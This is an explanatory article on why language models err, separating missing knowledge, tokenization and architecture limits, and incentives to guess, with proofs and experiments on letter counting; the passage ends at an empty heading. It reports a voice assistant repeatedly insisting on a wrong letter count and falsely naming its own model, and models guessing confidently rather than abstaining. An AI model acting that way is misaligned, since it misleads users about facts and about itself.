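# Why language models get things wrong: telling limits of representation from missing knowledge and bad incentives

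## One wrong answer, several possible causes

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a very large amount of writing, then train it further to answer questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on such models. Some of their answers are wrong, occasionally on questions that a schoolchild would get right. The model may lack a fact, or it may have the fact but receive the question in a form that makes the fact hard to use. Training may also have taught it to guess when it could have declined to answer. These causes need different fixes, but the wrong answer usually looks the same whichever one produced it.

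A video from September 13, 2026 shows how hard it is to tell what caused a wrong answer from the answer alone. A content creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". According to Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User*, the assistant spelled the word aloud correctly but counted three e's, and repeated that count each time Husk objected. The correct count is four. The assistant had also wrongly said that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that the voice mode still ran on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so in this conversation.

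The video is therefore no evidence about GPT-6. *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reported that GPT-Live-1 had already answered "two" to this question in July, on the day of its release, and that another user caught it miscounting the r's in "strawberry". According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the voice model keeps the conversation going, and a second model, at launch GPT-5.5, takes over when a question needs a web search or longer reasoning. Outside developers can pair the voice model with models and tools they choose themselves (OpenAI, *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*), so two products built on GPT-Live-1 may well answer the same question differently. Diagnosing a wrong answer has to start with identifying which system answered and which of its components were involved.

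### From text to answer

Text models receive numbers instead of letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are chunks often several letters or digits long, and replaces each chunk with a number. *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024) shows that the tokenizer of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and replaces them with 496, 675 and 15717. The number 15717 doesn't indicate that "berry" contains two r's, so the model has to learn this during training, for instance from passages that spell the word out.

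Most tokenizers are built with byte-pair encoding, which starts from very small units and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs together most often in a sample of text. Common strings therefore end up whole and rare ones in pieces. According to *The difference between tokens and words* (2025), "trumpet" with a space before it is a single token, while "flugelhorn" takes four ("fl", "ug", "el" and "horn"). Numbers go through the same process, and 127 is one token in the tokenizer of the older GPT-2, according to *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025). The splits differ from model to model, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) illustrates with "strawberry". They can also change with a capital letter or a leading space. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average for English at roughly four characters per token.

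The usual explanation for letter-counting errors is that models process text as tokens rather than letters. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, objects that "strawberry" is a very common word, so its tokens should be familiar to a model however the tokenizer splits it. But a token can appear millions of times in running text and only rarely be spelled out, so a model can be familiar with it and still have little information about its letters.

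Once the text has been converted to numbers, the network processes them layer by layer and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which completes a single pass. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. If the prompt allows only a number as the answer, the model has to do the whole count in one pass, through a fixed number of layers. Reasoning loosens this constraint because the model writes intermediate steps before its final answer. Each token in those steps gets its own pass, and later passes can use what earlier ones wrote. Many products hide these steps from the user.

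The question, any documents that come with it and the model's reasoning must all fit in the context window, which is the most text, counted in tokens, that the model can handle at once.

Grading also matters, because developers tune models to do well on the tests used to compare them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this teaches models to guess, since a guess can earn the point, while declining to answer cannot.

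### Five causes

A knowledge gap is an error that occurs because the needed fact is neither stored in the model nor given in the input. If a private person's birthday never appeared in the training text, the model cannot recall it, however the question is phrased.

In a recall failure, the model has stored the fact, but the question does not bring it out. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the band Oasis, which played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig, but fail when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

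A representation limit keeps the model from putting available information into the form that the task needs. Three different parts of a system can impose one:

- The tokenizer can hide the units that the task is about, as when a question concerns the letters of "berry" and the model receives 15717.
- The architecture, meaning the design of the network, can allow too few steps. The first digit of the sum of two fifty-digit numbers may depend on a carry from the far right-hand column, and a model that must give that digit at once has a single pass in which to work the carry out.
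- The context length can cut off what matters. Kalai and colleagues recall the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Faced with "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model has only "out of" to go on, and cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow.

A use failure is harder to spot from outside. The needed information can be read from the model's internal state but does not reach the answer. Researchers detect this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from that state. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked small open models how often a letter occurs in a word. The models' answers were close to chance, although probes could recover the correct count from most layers with over 80% accuracy.

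The last cause is incentive error, where the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, because training or grading rewards guessing. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

That example also contains a knowledge gap. Incentive error nearly always occurs with another cause, because it explains why the model gave a wrong answer, while the other four causes explain why it didn't produce the right one.

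### What each cause predicts

Researchers can separate the causes with an intervention test, in which they change one suspected cause, hold the rest fixed, and see whether the error goes away, but holding the rest fixed is hard. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven older models count the items in a list. The wording of the question stayed the same while the lists changed from common English words to random strings, which needed about four times as many tokens per item. Accuracy rose in all seven models, by 7 to 24 percentage points, which counts against the simple idea that more tokens make counting harder. But random strings are also easier to tell apart than common words, so the change of list altered two things at once.

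The same method applies when a model, answering in a single pass, says that "strawberry" has two r's. A tester could put spaces between the letters, which gives each letter its own token, or let the model reason before it answers. The tester could also supply the relevant fact, that "straw" has one r and "berry" has two, or tell the model that "I don't know" will earn partial credit and a wrong answer none. The question is only a few tokens long, so context length isn't the cause.

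| Cause of the wrong count | Word spelled out | Reasoning allowed | Fact supplied | Abstaining earns credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap: the model has not stored the spelling | Error goes away | Error stays | Error goes away | Wrong count stays |
| Recall failure: the question does not bring the stored spelling out | Error goes away | Error goes away if the steps bring the spelling out | Error goes away | Wrong count stays |
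| Representation limit, tokenizer | Error goes away | Error goes away if the steps list the letters | Error goes away | Wrong count stays |
| Representation limit, architecture: one pass is too short for the count | Error stays | Error goes away | Error goes away, since only 1 + 2 remains | Wrong count stays |
| Use failure: the count is present inside but does not reach the answer | Error may stay | Either outcome is possible | Error may stay | Wrong count stays |
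| Incentive error: the model guesses | Error goes away if this removes the doubt | Same | Same | "I don't know" replaces the wrong count |

These predictions assume that each error has a single cause, and some columns are more informative than others. Supplying the fact nearly gives the model the answer, so a success there proves little, while a failure would strongly suggest that information is being lost as the model produces its output. Spelling the word out both changes the tokens and supplies the spelling, so any improvement could come from either change. To rule out a knowledge gap, a tester can ask the model to spell the word. Recall failure and the tokenizer limit lead to the same predictions in every column, because the tokenizer is the reason the model has to recall a word's spelling. Separating those two causes would require models that differ only in their tokenizers.

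Some evidence already supports the reasoning column. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's there are in "DEEPSEEK", a word that reaches the model as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". In ten trials it answered "2" or "3". DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, went through the letters one at a time and correctly counted one. Reasoning now fixes most counting within a single word. Assuming the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that V3 was a poor model for the task. The comparison is not a strict intervention test, since R1 also had additional training. R1 also left out an E when it spelled the word, in the excerpt they print (D-E-E-P-S-E-K), which didn't affect its count of D's but would have made a count of E's wrong.

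In the "seventeen" video, the spelling was right but the count was wrong, which rules out both a gap in the model's knowledge of the spelling and a failure to recall it. The tokenizer is also a doubtful explanation. GPT-Live engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that audio streams directly into and out of the voice model, so an account based on chunks of written text may not apply to speech. Husk's recording would fit an architectural limit, a use failure, or a pull toward the answer already given. Only measurements inside the model could distinguish between them.

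Text models have made the same kind of mistake. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) reproduces an answer in which a model spells out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y and then counts two r's. The paper attributes the error to tokenization together with poorly learned reasoning. That seems fair, since the model had already written out the letters and tokenization alone could hardly explain the miscount.

Causes can also work against each other. In a transcript from *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a reasoning model correctly finds the r's in "strawberry" at positions 3, 8 and 9, then writes that it must be wrong, "because I remember strawberry having two Rs". It checks the spelling again, wavers several more times and settles on three. The model got the right count by writing out the steps, and a false association from training nearly overrode it. If the model had stopped a few lines earlier,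 a grader would have recorded one more letter-counting error, and that record would not have shown the correct count that came before it.

A correct answer can also have several causes. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that in November 2025 the leading chatbots got the plain "strawberry" question right but still made mistakes on small variations, including misspelled and made-up words. The paper also presents signs that developers had trained the famous answer into their models. A model that has memorized "three" can answer correctly without counting, so anyone running the tests in the table today would do better with a word that isn't already a well-known test.

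Accuracy alone cannot distinguish these causes. Calderon and colleagues point out that a missing fact and an inaccessible one lower a model's score equally, although they call for different remedies. The same problem arises with counting. If a model gets 60 of 100 letter counts right, its score is the same whether the 40 errors were all guesses or the right number was present inside the model every time.

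## What theory says a model cannot know and cannot compute

Test scores measure how often a model errs, whereas theoretical proofs show that every model of a certain kind must make certain errors. Statistical proofs concern facts that no model could have learned from its training text. Proofs from the theory of computation concern answers that a network cannot work out in a single pass, even when the input contains everything it needs. Both kinds are relevant to letter counting, though less directly than they may seem to be.

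### Judging statements and generating them

Kalai and colleagues begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. They prove that the resulting model, called a base model, would in many cases produce falsehoods even if every statement in its training text were true. Their proof compares generation with a task that looks easier, reading a finished statement and deciding whether it is valid, which they call the Is-It-Valid problem. They reason that a model that generates only valid statements must in effect be able to tell them from invalid ones, so where validity is hard to judge, the model will also generate errors.

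To make this exact, sort all plausible statements into a valid set V and a set of errors E, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. Half the items on the Is-It-Valid test come from V, as often as the training text contains them. The other half come from E, with every error equally likely. Any base model can act as the judge. It passes a statement as valid if its own probability of generating that statement is above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The bound is then

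err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where

- err is the probability that the model generates an error;
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong;
- |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to errors, which is small when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones;
- δ is the mismatch between model and training text at the threshold. Add up the probabilities that the model gives to all the statements it passes, add up how often the training text contains those same statements, and take the difference, ignoring the sign.

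The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately. Each error above the threshold makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, and the judge wrongly passes it. The model generates it with probability greater than 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Below the threshold, the judge wrongly rejects valid statements. If these make up a share b of the training text, they make up b/2 of the test. The model's total probability for everything below the threshold is within δ of b. At most |V|/|E| of that falls on valid statements, because there are at most |V| of them and each has probability at most 1/|E|. The remaining probability, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, falls on errors. Adding the two parts gives the bound.

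A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Ignoring leap years, a person has one valid birthday and 364 wrong ones. Suppose a model has never seen the date but always names one, spreading its probability evenly. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date and is wrong on the half of the test made up of true dates. No statement lies above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 363/364, just below the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

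A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, and the bound allows for this through δ. If the training text nearly always gives a date, this model puts all its probability on a reply that the text rarely contains, so δ is close to 1 and the right-hand side drops to zero or below.

The argument therefore depends on whether δ is small in practice. Pretraining lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x. If we multiply the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale so that the total is one again, the slope of the loss at s = 1 has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, training could still easily lower the loss by nudging s up or down. A model flexible enough to make that adjustment should therefore end up with a small δ.

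A small δ is a weak form of calibration, the agreement between a forecaster's probabilities and what happens. A model can have a small δ without knowing much, and the model that spread its guesses over the whole year had a δ of zero. A small δ is also typical of base models in particular. Measurements of GPT-4 that Kalai and colleagues reprint show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but later training can make a model less calibrated. They therefore reject the view that falsehoods are inevitable. A database of answers joined to a calculator would never produce one if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. They treat the survival of falsehoods after later training as a separate question, and explain it by scoring rules that reward guessing.

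The bound applies to any network architecture, including models that don't predict one word at a time. It is useful only when wrong answers far outnumber right ones. A true-or-false question has one wrong answer, so |E| is 1, the term |V|/|E| is at least 1, and the bound is vacuous.

### Facts without a pattern

Judging is hardest where the facts follow no pattern. OpenAI's summary of the paper by Kalai and colleagues contrasts spelling, which follows consistent patterns that models learn as they get larger, with a pet's birthday, which nothing else in the training text would help to predict. The paper models such arbitrary facts as questions that each have one correct answer, picked at random and independently of the others, so knowing a million birthdays does not help to predict the next one.

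Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate to estimate how many of these facts a model misses. This rate is the number of questions that the training data answers exactly once, divided by the total number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, they expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The model may have memorized the facts it saw once, but those facts serve as a proxy for the ones that never appeared in the training data. Alan Turing showed that the share of a sample made up of things seen exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new.

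The full theorem subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate. The first is δ, and the second is 2/|E|, which is about half a percentage point for birthdays. The third, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, covers sampling error, where N is the number of training examples. The resulting bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. The third correction can be large when N is smaller. With the example's singleton rate of 20% and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 18% for a hundred million training examples, but less than 8% for one million.

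There is also an upper bound close to the lower one. Kalai and colleagues describe a learner that memorizes every answer it sees, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses at random. Its error rate is just below the singleton rate, give or take sampling error. Because its memory is perfect, its errors all come from missing knowledge combined with answering as often as the training text does. A real model that does worse must have some other fault.

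Invented references are probably such a case. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a revised version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026, considers several kinds of fact. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is practically zero, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles also tend to appear several times, on personal pages, in publication lists and in other works' references, yet models are notorious for making them up. The singleton rate can't explain these errors, though they don't contradict the theorem, which only sets a minimum. The *Nature* version suggests that the model represents the facts poorly, since neural networks store facts less reliably than databases do, but a failure to recall well-represented facts could produce the same errors.

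### Models that cannot fit the pattern

Letter counts, unlike birthdays, follow a simple rule. Kalai and colleagues attribute letter-counting errors to a "poor model", which means either that no model of that type could represent the rule, or that some could but the model in question is a bad fit.

They measure the first situation with a quantity written opt(G). Take one type of model and consider every possible setting of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each setting, with each possible threshold, gives a judge for the Is-It-Valid test, and G is the collection of all these judges. opt(G) is the error rate of the best one. No judge in G can do better, so opt(G) can replace err_iiv in the bound. If the question has exactly one right answer among C choices, there is a neater version without δ:

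err ≥ 2·(1 − 1/C)·opt(G)

The bound can be worked out in full for trigram models, which predict each word from only the previous two. Suppose the prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" are equally likely, and the only endings are "her mind" and "his mind", each right for one prompt and wrong for the other. A trigram model uses only "out of", so it must give "her mind" the same probability after both prompts. Any judge made from it must then return the same verdict on "She … her mind" and "He … her mind", and one of those verdicts is wrong. The same is true of "his mind", so every such judge gets exactly half the test wrong and opt(G) is 1/2. With C = 2, the bound is 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2.

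If the model picks "her mind" with probability q, it errs with probability 1 − q after "She" and q after "He", so its average error rate is 1/2 whatever q is. More training text would not help. The model's context would have to reach back eight words to include the pronoun, and the data that such word-counting models need grows exponentially with the length of that context.

### DEEPSEEK again

Kalai and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the D's in "DEEPSEEK" as a modern example of a poor model. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted them correctly. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than V3, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. Calling V3 the poorer model assumes that it and R1 had similar training data.

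That assumption holds up well for pretraining. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek built R1 by further training DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model it also used to make V3. R1 almost certainly kept the tokenizer too, because a base model's parameters are fitted to one set of token numbers and would be of little use with another. Both models would then have received the word as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". Since R1 got the right count from those tokens, they had not destroyed the information needed for it. V3 lacked a way to use that information in the single pass before it had to output a number.

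Later training makes the comparison less clean. R1 went through reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on questions with checkable answers, including about 15,000 logic problems. Some of these were cipher puzzles that require manipulating strings of characters. R1 may have counted correctly because it could write out steps, or partly because its training included working letter by letter. Making R1 answer immediately and letting V3 spell the word first would separate these two explanations.

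Unlike the trigram, this example doesn't show that opt(G) is large. R1 started from V3's base model, so if the written reasoning counts as part of the answer, R1 and V3 are two parameter settings of one type of model. R1's success then shows that the type can do the task and that V3 is merely a bad fit. If only answers given in a single pass count, R1's success is no evidence either way, because R1 did not answer in a single pass. Kalai and colleagues do not calculate opt(G) for this case. They add that the question may have been unlike anything in V3's training text, although they think this is the smaller factor.

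In the corresponding passage, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* omits the comparison with R1 and gives a simpler reason, that tokens are poorly suited to counting letters. This is true but incomplete, and the older version had better evidence about the source of the difficulty.

### A letter count is a sum over tokens

Tokens keep the information needed to count letters. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) states the proposition that if joining the text of the tokens gives back the original text, then the number of times a letter occurs in the original is the sum of its counts in the tokens. This holds because every occurrence of a letter sits inside exactly one token. For example, if "strawberry" is split into "str", "aw" and "berry", the count of r's is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3.

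A tokenizer has a finite vocabulary, so a model could in principle store a table of the letters in each token and count the letters in a text by adding up the entries, without receiving the letters separately. However, some tokenizers normalize the text first, for instance by changing unusual characters to standard ones, and the table can't recover whatever that step removes. Adding up the entries also doesn't answer every question about spelling. For example, a double letter can be split across two tokens, and then neither token's entry would show it.

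Boman is careful to claim only that exact counting is representable. Whether a particular model has learned the whole table is another matter.

### What one pass can compute

Some questions are too hard for any practical model to answer reliably, whatever its design. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program can tell the right decryption from a wrong one, and a calibrated model that answers will nearly always be wrong. Most failures blamed on architecture involve much easier questions, where the limits depend on how the network works.

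Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. In each layer, a step called attention brings information to every position by taking a weighted average of the lists at earlier positions. A small network then processes each position separately. The number of layers is fixed, however long the text is.

A layer that averages its inputs and has no information about position can work out proportions but not counts, because a sequence and the same sequence written twice have the same average (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, 2024). Telling the network how long the text is removes this limit, but precision becomes a problem as texts grow. The average of a hundred 1s and a 0 is about 0.9901, and adding one more 1 raises it to about 0.9902. A computer that keeps three decimal places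 stores both as 0.990, and later layers cannot recover the difference. Barbero and colleagues studied how different inputs become indistinguishable in this way in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024). The problem affects long, repetitive inputs, where one extra item hardly changes the average, and matters little for a word of three or four tokens.

How well a transformer can count also depends on how its embedding size d, the length of the list of numbers representing each token, compares with the number m of different tokens. If d is at least m, each different token can have its own place in the list. For the sequence a a b b a c c d a, the average of the lists then holds 4/9 in the place for a, 2/9 for b, 2/9 for c and 1/9 for d. Multiplying these by the sequence length, nine, gives the exact counts. Yehudai and colleagues prove that one layer is enough for this.

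Their construction can be combined with Boman's sum. Suppose that 26 entries in each token's embedding hold the number of times each letter appears in that token. For "strawberry", split into three tokens, the entries for r are 1, 0 and 2. Their average is 1, and multiplying by the number of tokens gives 3. A transformer with the right parameters could therefore count the letters of a short word from its tokens in one layer, with no written steps. If a model fails at this in a single pass, it has not learned the entries or the procedure.

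Counting becomes difficult again when the items come from a large vocabulary, since d is usually much smaller than m in real models. Tokens then have to share places, so each one adds a little to the tallies of others. If m is at least 2d, the averaging method's error on some inputs grows at least as fast as the square root of the text's length. Yehudai and colleagues describe a second method, in which a token attends only to copies of itself. With c copies, each gets a weight of 1/c, and the small network turns 1/c back into c. This works with a much shorter embedding, but weights such as 1/100 and 1/101 are so close that the small network has to grow in proportion to the length of the text.

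They also prove a general limit. For a transformer with any fixed number of layers, there is a sequence of N + 1 tokens on which the count is wrong by at least

N/2 − K·R/(m^(1/d) − 1)

Here R limits the size of the embeddings, and K limits how strongly the network can magnify a small difference between two inputs. With d fixed, m^(1/d) rises as the vocabulary grows, so the second term shrinks and the error approaches half the length of the text. (The paper's commentary has m^(1/d) falling towards 1, which is the wrong way round, but the formula stands.)

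This limit is very loose at realistic sizes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an embedding size of 4,096, the second term is about 355·K·R. Even if K and R were both 1, the bound would rule out nothing for texts shorter than about 700 tokens, and K multiplies from layer to layer, so it can be enormous in a deep network. The theorem explains why counting might be hard to learn and to keep stable, but it doesn't explain a miscount in a shopping list. The same paper's experiments on small models are better evidence about what happens in practice.

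A stronger result applies to a weaker network, the one-layer transformer, and a harder task. The task is to find how often the most common token in a text occurs. Suppose each half of the text lists a set of distinct tokens. The highest count is 2 if the sets share a token and 1 if they don't, so the answer reveals whether the sets overlap. Computer scientists have long known how much information two parties, each holding one set, must exchange to find that out. In a one-layer transformer, all of that information must pass through attention, whose capacity is limited by the number of attention units, the numerical precision and d. Unless the product of those three grows with the size of the vocabulary or the length of the text, whichever is smaller, the network must fail on some inputs, however large its other parts are. The argument doesn't extend to two layers, because the network can then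 spread intermediate results over the whole text.

Results about networks with a fixed number of layers also depend on their assumptions. Hahn (2020) proved limits on what attention networks of this kind can do with hierarchical languages, such as correctly nested brackets. Yao and colleagues (2021) proved that such networks can handle brackets nested to a limited depth. Boman notes that the two results do not conflict, because they concern different kinds of network and make different assumptions about precision and attention.

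Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), cited by Yehudai and colleagues, proved a broader limit. In one pass, a transformer with bounded precision can solve only problems in a class called uniform TC0. Roughly, these are the problems that a circuit can solve when its width can grow with the input but its depth is fixed, and its components can take majority votes. Complexity theorists place the task of tracking the order of five objects through a long series of swaps outside this class. Counting is inside it, and so is adding two long numbers, because a circuit can compute all the carries in parallel. The theorem therefore cannot explain a model's errors on either of these two tasks, although a trained model may still have failed to learn a method that the class allows.

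### What written steps add

Reasoning changes these limits because the written steps serve as memory from one pass to the next. To track the five objects, a model could write down their new order after every swap. Each pass would then only have to apply one swap to an order already written down, which is easy for a network of fixed depth.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) proved that a transformer can compute more when it writes out intermediate steps, and that how much more depends on the number of steps allowed and on details of the architecture. Schuurmans and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can in principle carry out any computation, provided that it can generate text without limit and that its context window moves along that text. Both results concern what a model could do with suitable parameters. An actual model may write incorrect steps or fail to use its steps in later passes.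 When Yehudai and colleagues had Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, count step by step, its accuracy still fell sharply on longer sequences. It lost its place and inserted items that were not in the list.

Boman suggests a way to test whether the content of the steps improves the model's answers. A tester can compare a direct answer with answers given after the model's own steps, a correct set supplied from outside, a set with one small mistake, and irrelevant text of the same length. If irrelevant text helped as much as correct steps, the gain would have to come from the extra passes alone.

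### From a class of models to one wrong answer

The proof that every trigram model must fail on the two prompts half the time also explains why any particular one fails there, so we can diagnose the failure without looking at the model's parameters or training text.

No equally simple explanation is available when a transformer miscounts letters. A proof that some transformer could do the task does not show that training found the right parameters. Most impossibility proofs concern inputs that grow without limit, and they hold only under particular assumptions about depth and precision. Boman also warns that a model's failure on a task does not establish that its architecture makes the task impossible.

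Yehudai and colleagues come close to making that inference. They tested four models of two to four billion parameters and found that errors rose with length in all of them. They call this "an inherent property of the architecture" rather than a symptom of poor training data. But two of the models, Qwen 2.5 and Phi 3.5, did far better than the others, which the researchers attribute to those models' training on code, mathematics and logic. If training makes that much difference, the remaining errors could also come from training.

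For a word as short as "DEEPSEEK", the proofs rule out two explanations, since the tokens preserve the count and a single pass is long enough to add it up. V3 could still have failed because it never learned which letters some of its tokens contain, because it had learned them but the question did not elicit them, or because it represented the right number internally but did not output it.

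## Experiments that change how text is split into tokens

Researchers can test whether tokens cause a miscount by giving a model the same letters split into different tokens and checking whether its answers improve. Two papers from October 2024 tried this and reached opposite conclusions. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (Zhang, Cao and You, 2024) found that the choice of tokens could change a model's counting accuracy by up to 80 percentage points. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) concluded that tokens were not the reason models miscount letters. The two teams used different text and different models and let the models reason in different experiments, and all of these differences matter.

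### Separators between letters

Zhang and colleagues generated random strings of a's and b's, 1,000 for each of three length ranges, and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, how many a's or b's each string contained. They had no access to the model's tokenizer, so they changed the strings. In a plain string such as "abaab", the tokenizer merges neighbouring letters into chunks of two to four. Adding a space or a comma after each letter keeps the letters apart, but the separator often merges with the letter next to it. Putting each letter in quotation marks and adding commas between them gives every letter its own token. The model had to either answer at once or write down its running count after each letter.

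Accuracy in counting the a's was as follows:

| Format of the string | 10–20 letters, direct answer | 10–20 letters, reasoning | 30–40 letters, direct answer | 30–40 letters, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.1% | 45.7% | 6.4% | 2.0% |
| Spaces | 46.2% | 58.4% | 7.5% | 10.9% |
| Commas and spaces | 56.0% | 55.4% | 10.2% | 28.1% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 50.7% | 96.8% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

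Accuracy rose greatly only when the letters were separated and the model could reason. Separators alone raised accuracy by 16 to 26 points on short strings and by less than four on long ones. Reasoning alone raised accuracy on short plain strings but lowered it on long ones, although Zhang and colleagues write at one point that it helped in all cases. A likely explanation is that a model working through a plain string has to turn each token into letters, and if it can't identify a token's letters, the error carries through the rest of its count. The errors fit this explanation. On the longest plain strings, every wrong count of the a's was too low, sometimes by a lot, whereas with separate letters most errors were only one to three too low.

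The direct answers to long strings, however, were about equally bad in all four formats, so tokens hiding the letters can't be the main reason for these errors.

Separators reveal letters, but they also mark where one item ends and the next begins, which could help a model keep its place even if it knew the letters of every token. The comma format is a partial control because commas mark the items about as clearly as quotation marks do. When reasoning about short strings, GPT-4o mini scored 55.4% with commas and 96.8% with quotation marks, which suggests that the tokens themselves made a difference. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that the team tested only with reasoning, did slightly better with commas. On long strings it scored 50.6% with plain text, 91.4% with commas and 87.3% with quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the additional tokens made its written steps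 too long. A stricter control would put the same marks around the multi-letter chunks that the tokenizer already produces, which would keep the letters hidden.

One of their side results is hard to explain by tokens hiding the letters inside them, because each letter had its own token. In strings that mixed four letters, GPT-4o mini counted z's correctly 61.6% of the time but e's only 51.9%. They guess that the tokens for common letters carry other meanings that interfere with counting ("a", for example, is also a word).

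Strings of a's and b's also differ from words in that training text probably never spells out a token such as "abaa". A model therefore has less chance to learn that token's letters than those of "berry", so the experiment may exaggerate how much tokens matter for ordinary words.

### Three conjectures and 500 words

Xu and Ma did use ordinary words, 500 of them sampled from an English word list. They asked models how often a given letter occurs in a word, whether the word contains a given sequence of letters, how many letters it has, and how many distinct letters it has. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, counted a letter's occurrences correctly for 82.4% of the words. Eight open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters scored between 27.2% and 60.8%. The researchers then tested three common explanations and rejected all of them.

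Researchers tested tokenization by putting dashes, spaces or commas between the letters, by altering the words in ten other ways, and by bypassing the tokenizer to give the model single-letter tokens. Single-letter tokens left accuracy about the same or lowered it, and none of the alterations helped every model. Requiring an alteration to help every model is a demanding standard, since tokenization could cause errors in some models and not in others. Several of the alterations also barely test the idea. For example, deleting the "w" from "strawberry" leaves a word that the tokenizer still splits into chunks of several letters.

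To test whether models had too little training on letters, Xu and Ma wrote film reviews and social media posts letter by letter and asked the models to judge the sentiment. Accuracy fell only slightly, which they took as proof that the models can work with letters. But a model can do this task by putting t-e-r-r-i-b-l-e back together as "terrible", even if it can't break the token "terrible" into its letters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes models' tolerance of letter-by-letter input to this kind of reassembly.

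The third conjecture, which Xu and Ma took from Yehudai and colleagues, was that words with many different letters overload the model. They varied the number of different letters while holding word length fixed, then did the reverse. The number of different letters made no clear difference to GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3, but accuracy dropped as words grew beyond about ten letters. The result is fair, but the theory gave little reason to expect an effect from different letters here, since embeddings in models of this size can keep thousands of tokens distinct and no word in the sample had more than 13 different letters.

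A bigger problem with the letter-counting scores is that a program that always answered "one" would have come close to GPT-4o and beaten all eight open models. The letter to be counted always occurred at least once, and 1.22 times on average, so "one" must have been the right answer for at least 77% of the words. Datta and colleagues found that small Qwen and Gemma models come close to always answering "one". That habit scored near the chance level of 33% on their own test, but it would have scored nearly 80% on Xu and Ma's words. A change in accuracy on Xu and Ma's test could therefore mean that a model counts better, or only that it answers "one" more often.

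The wording of the question also affected scores. When Xu and Ma rephrased the letter-counting question in five ways, GPT-4o's score rose from 82.4% to between 85.2% and 93.4%, while Llama 3's went from 34.6% to between 22.4% and 55.4%. They conclude that wording isn't the cause of the failures, since no version helped consistently. But if rewording can shift a score by 10 or 20 points, an experiment that uses only one wording could easily miss a moderate effect of how the text is split into tokens.

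Their most solid finding is that GPT-4o came close to 100% on all four tasks when it reasoned before answering. Llama 3 said that "confusable" has two a's when it had to answer directly, but correctly found one after spelling the word out. In such cases the model can evidently work out the spelling from its tokens, which rules out a knowledge gap, but it can't reliably recall the letters and count them in a single pass.

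Training can improve a model's direct answers, but the improvement seems narrow. Xu and Ma trained Llama 3 on 10,000 worked examples of letter counting, and its score on that task rose from 34.6% to 70.4%, but its score on counting the different letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%. If the model had learned in general which letters each token contains, both scores should have risen.

### The same text in different tokens

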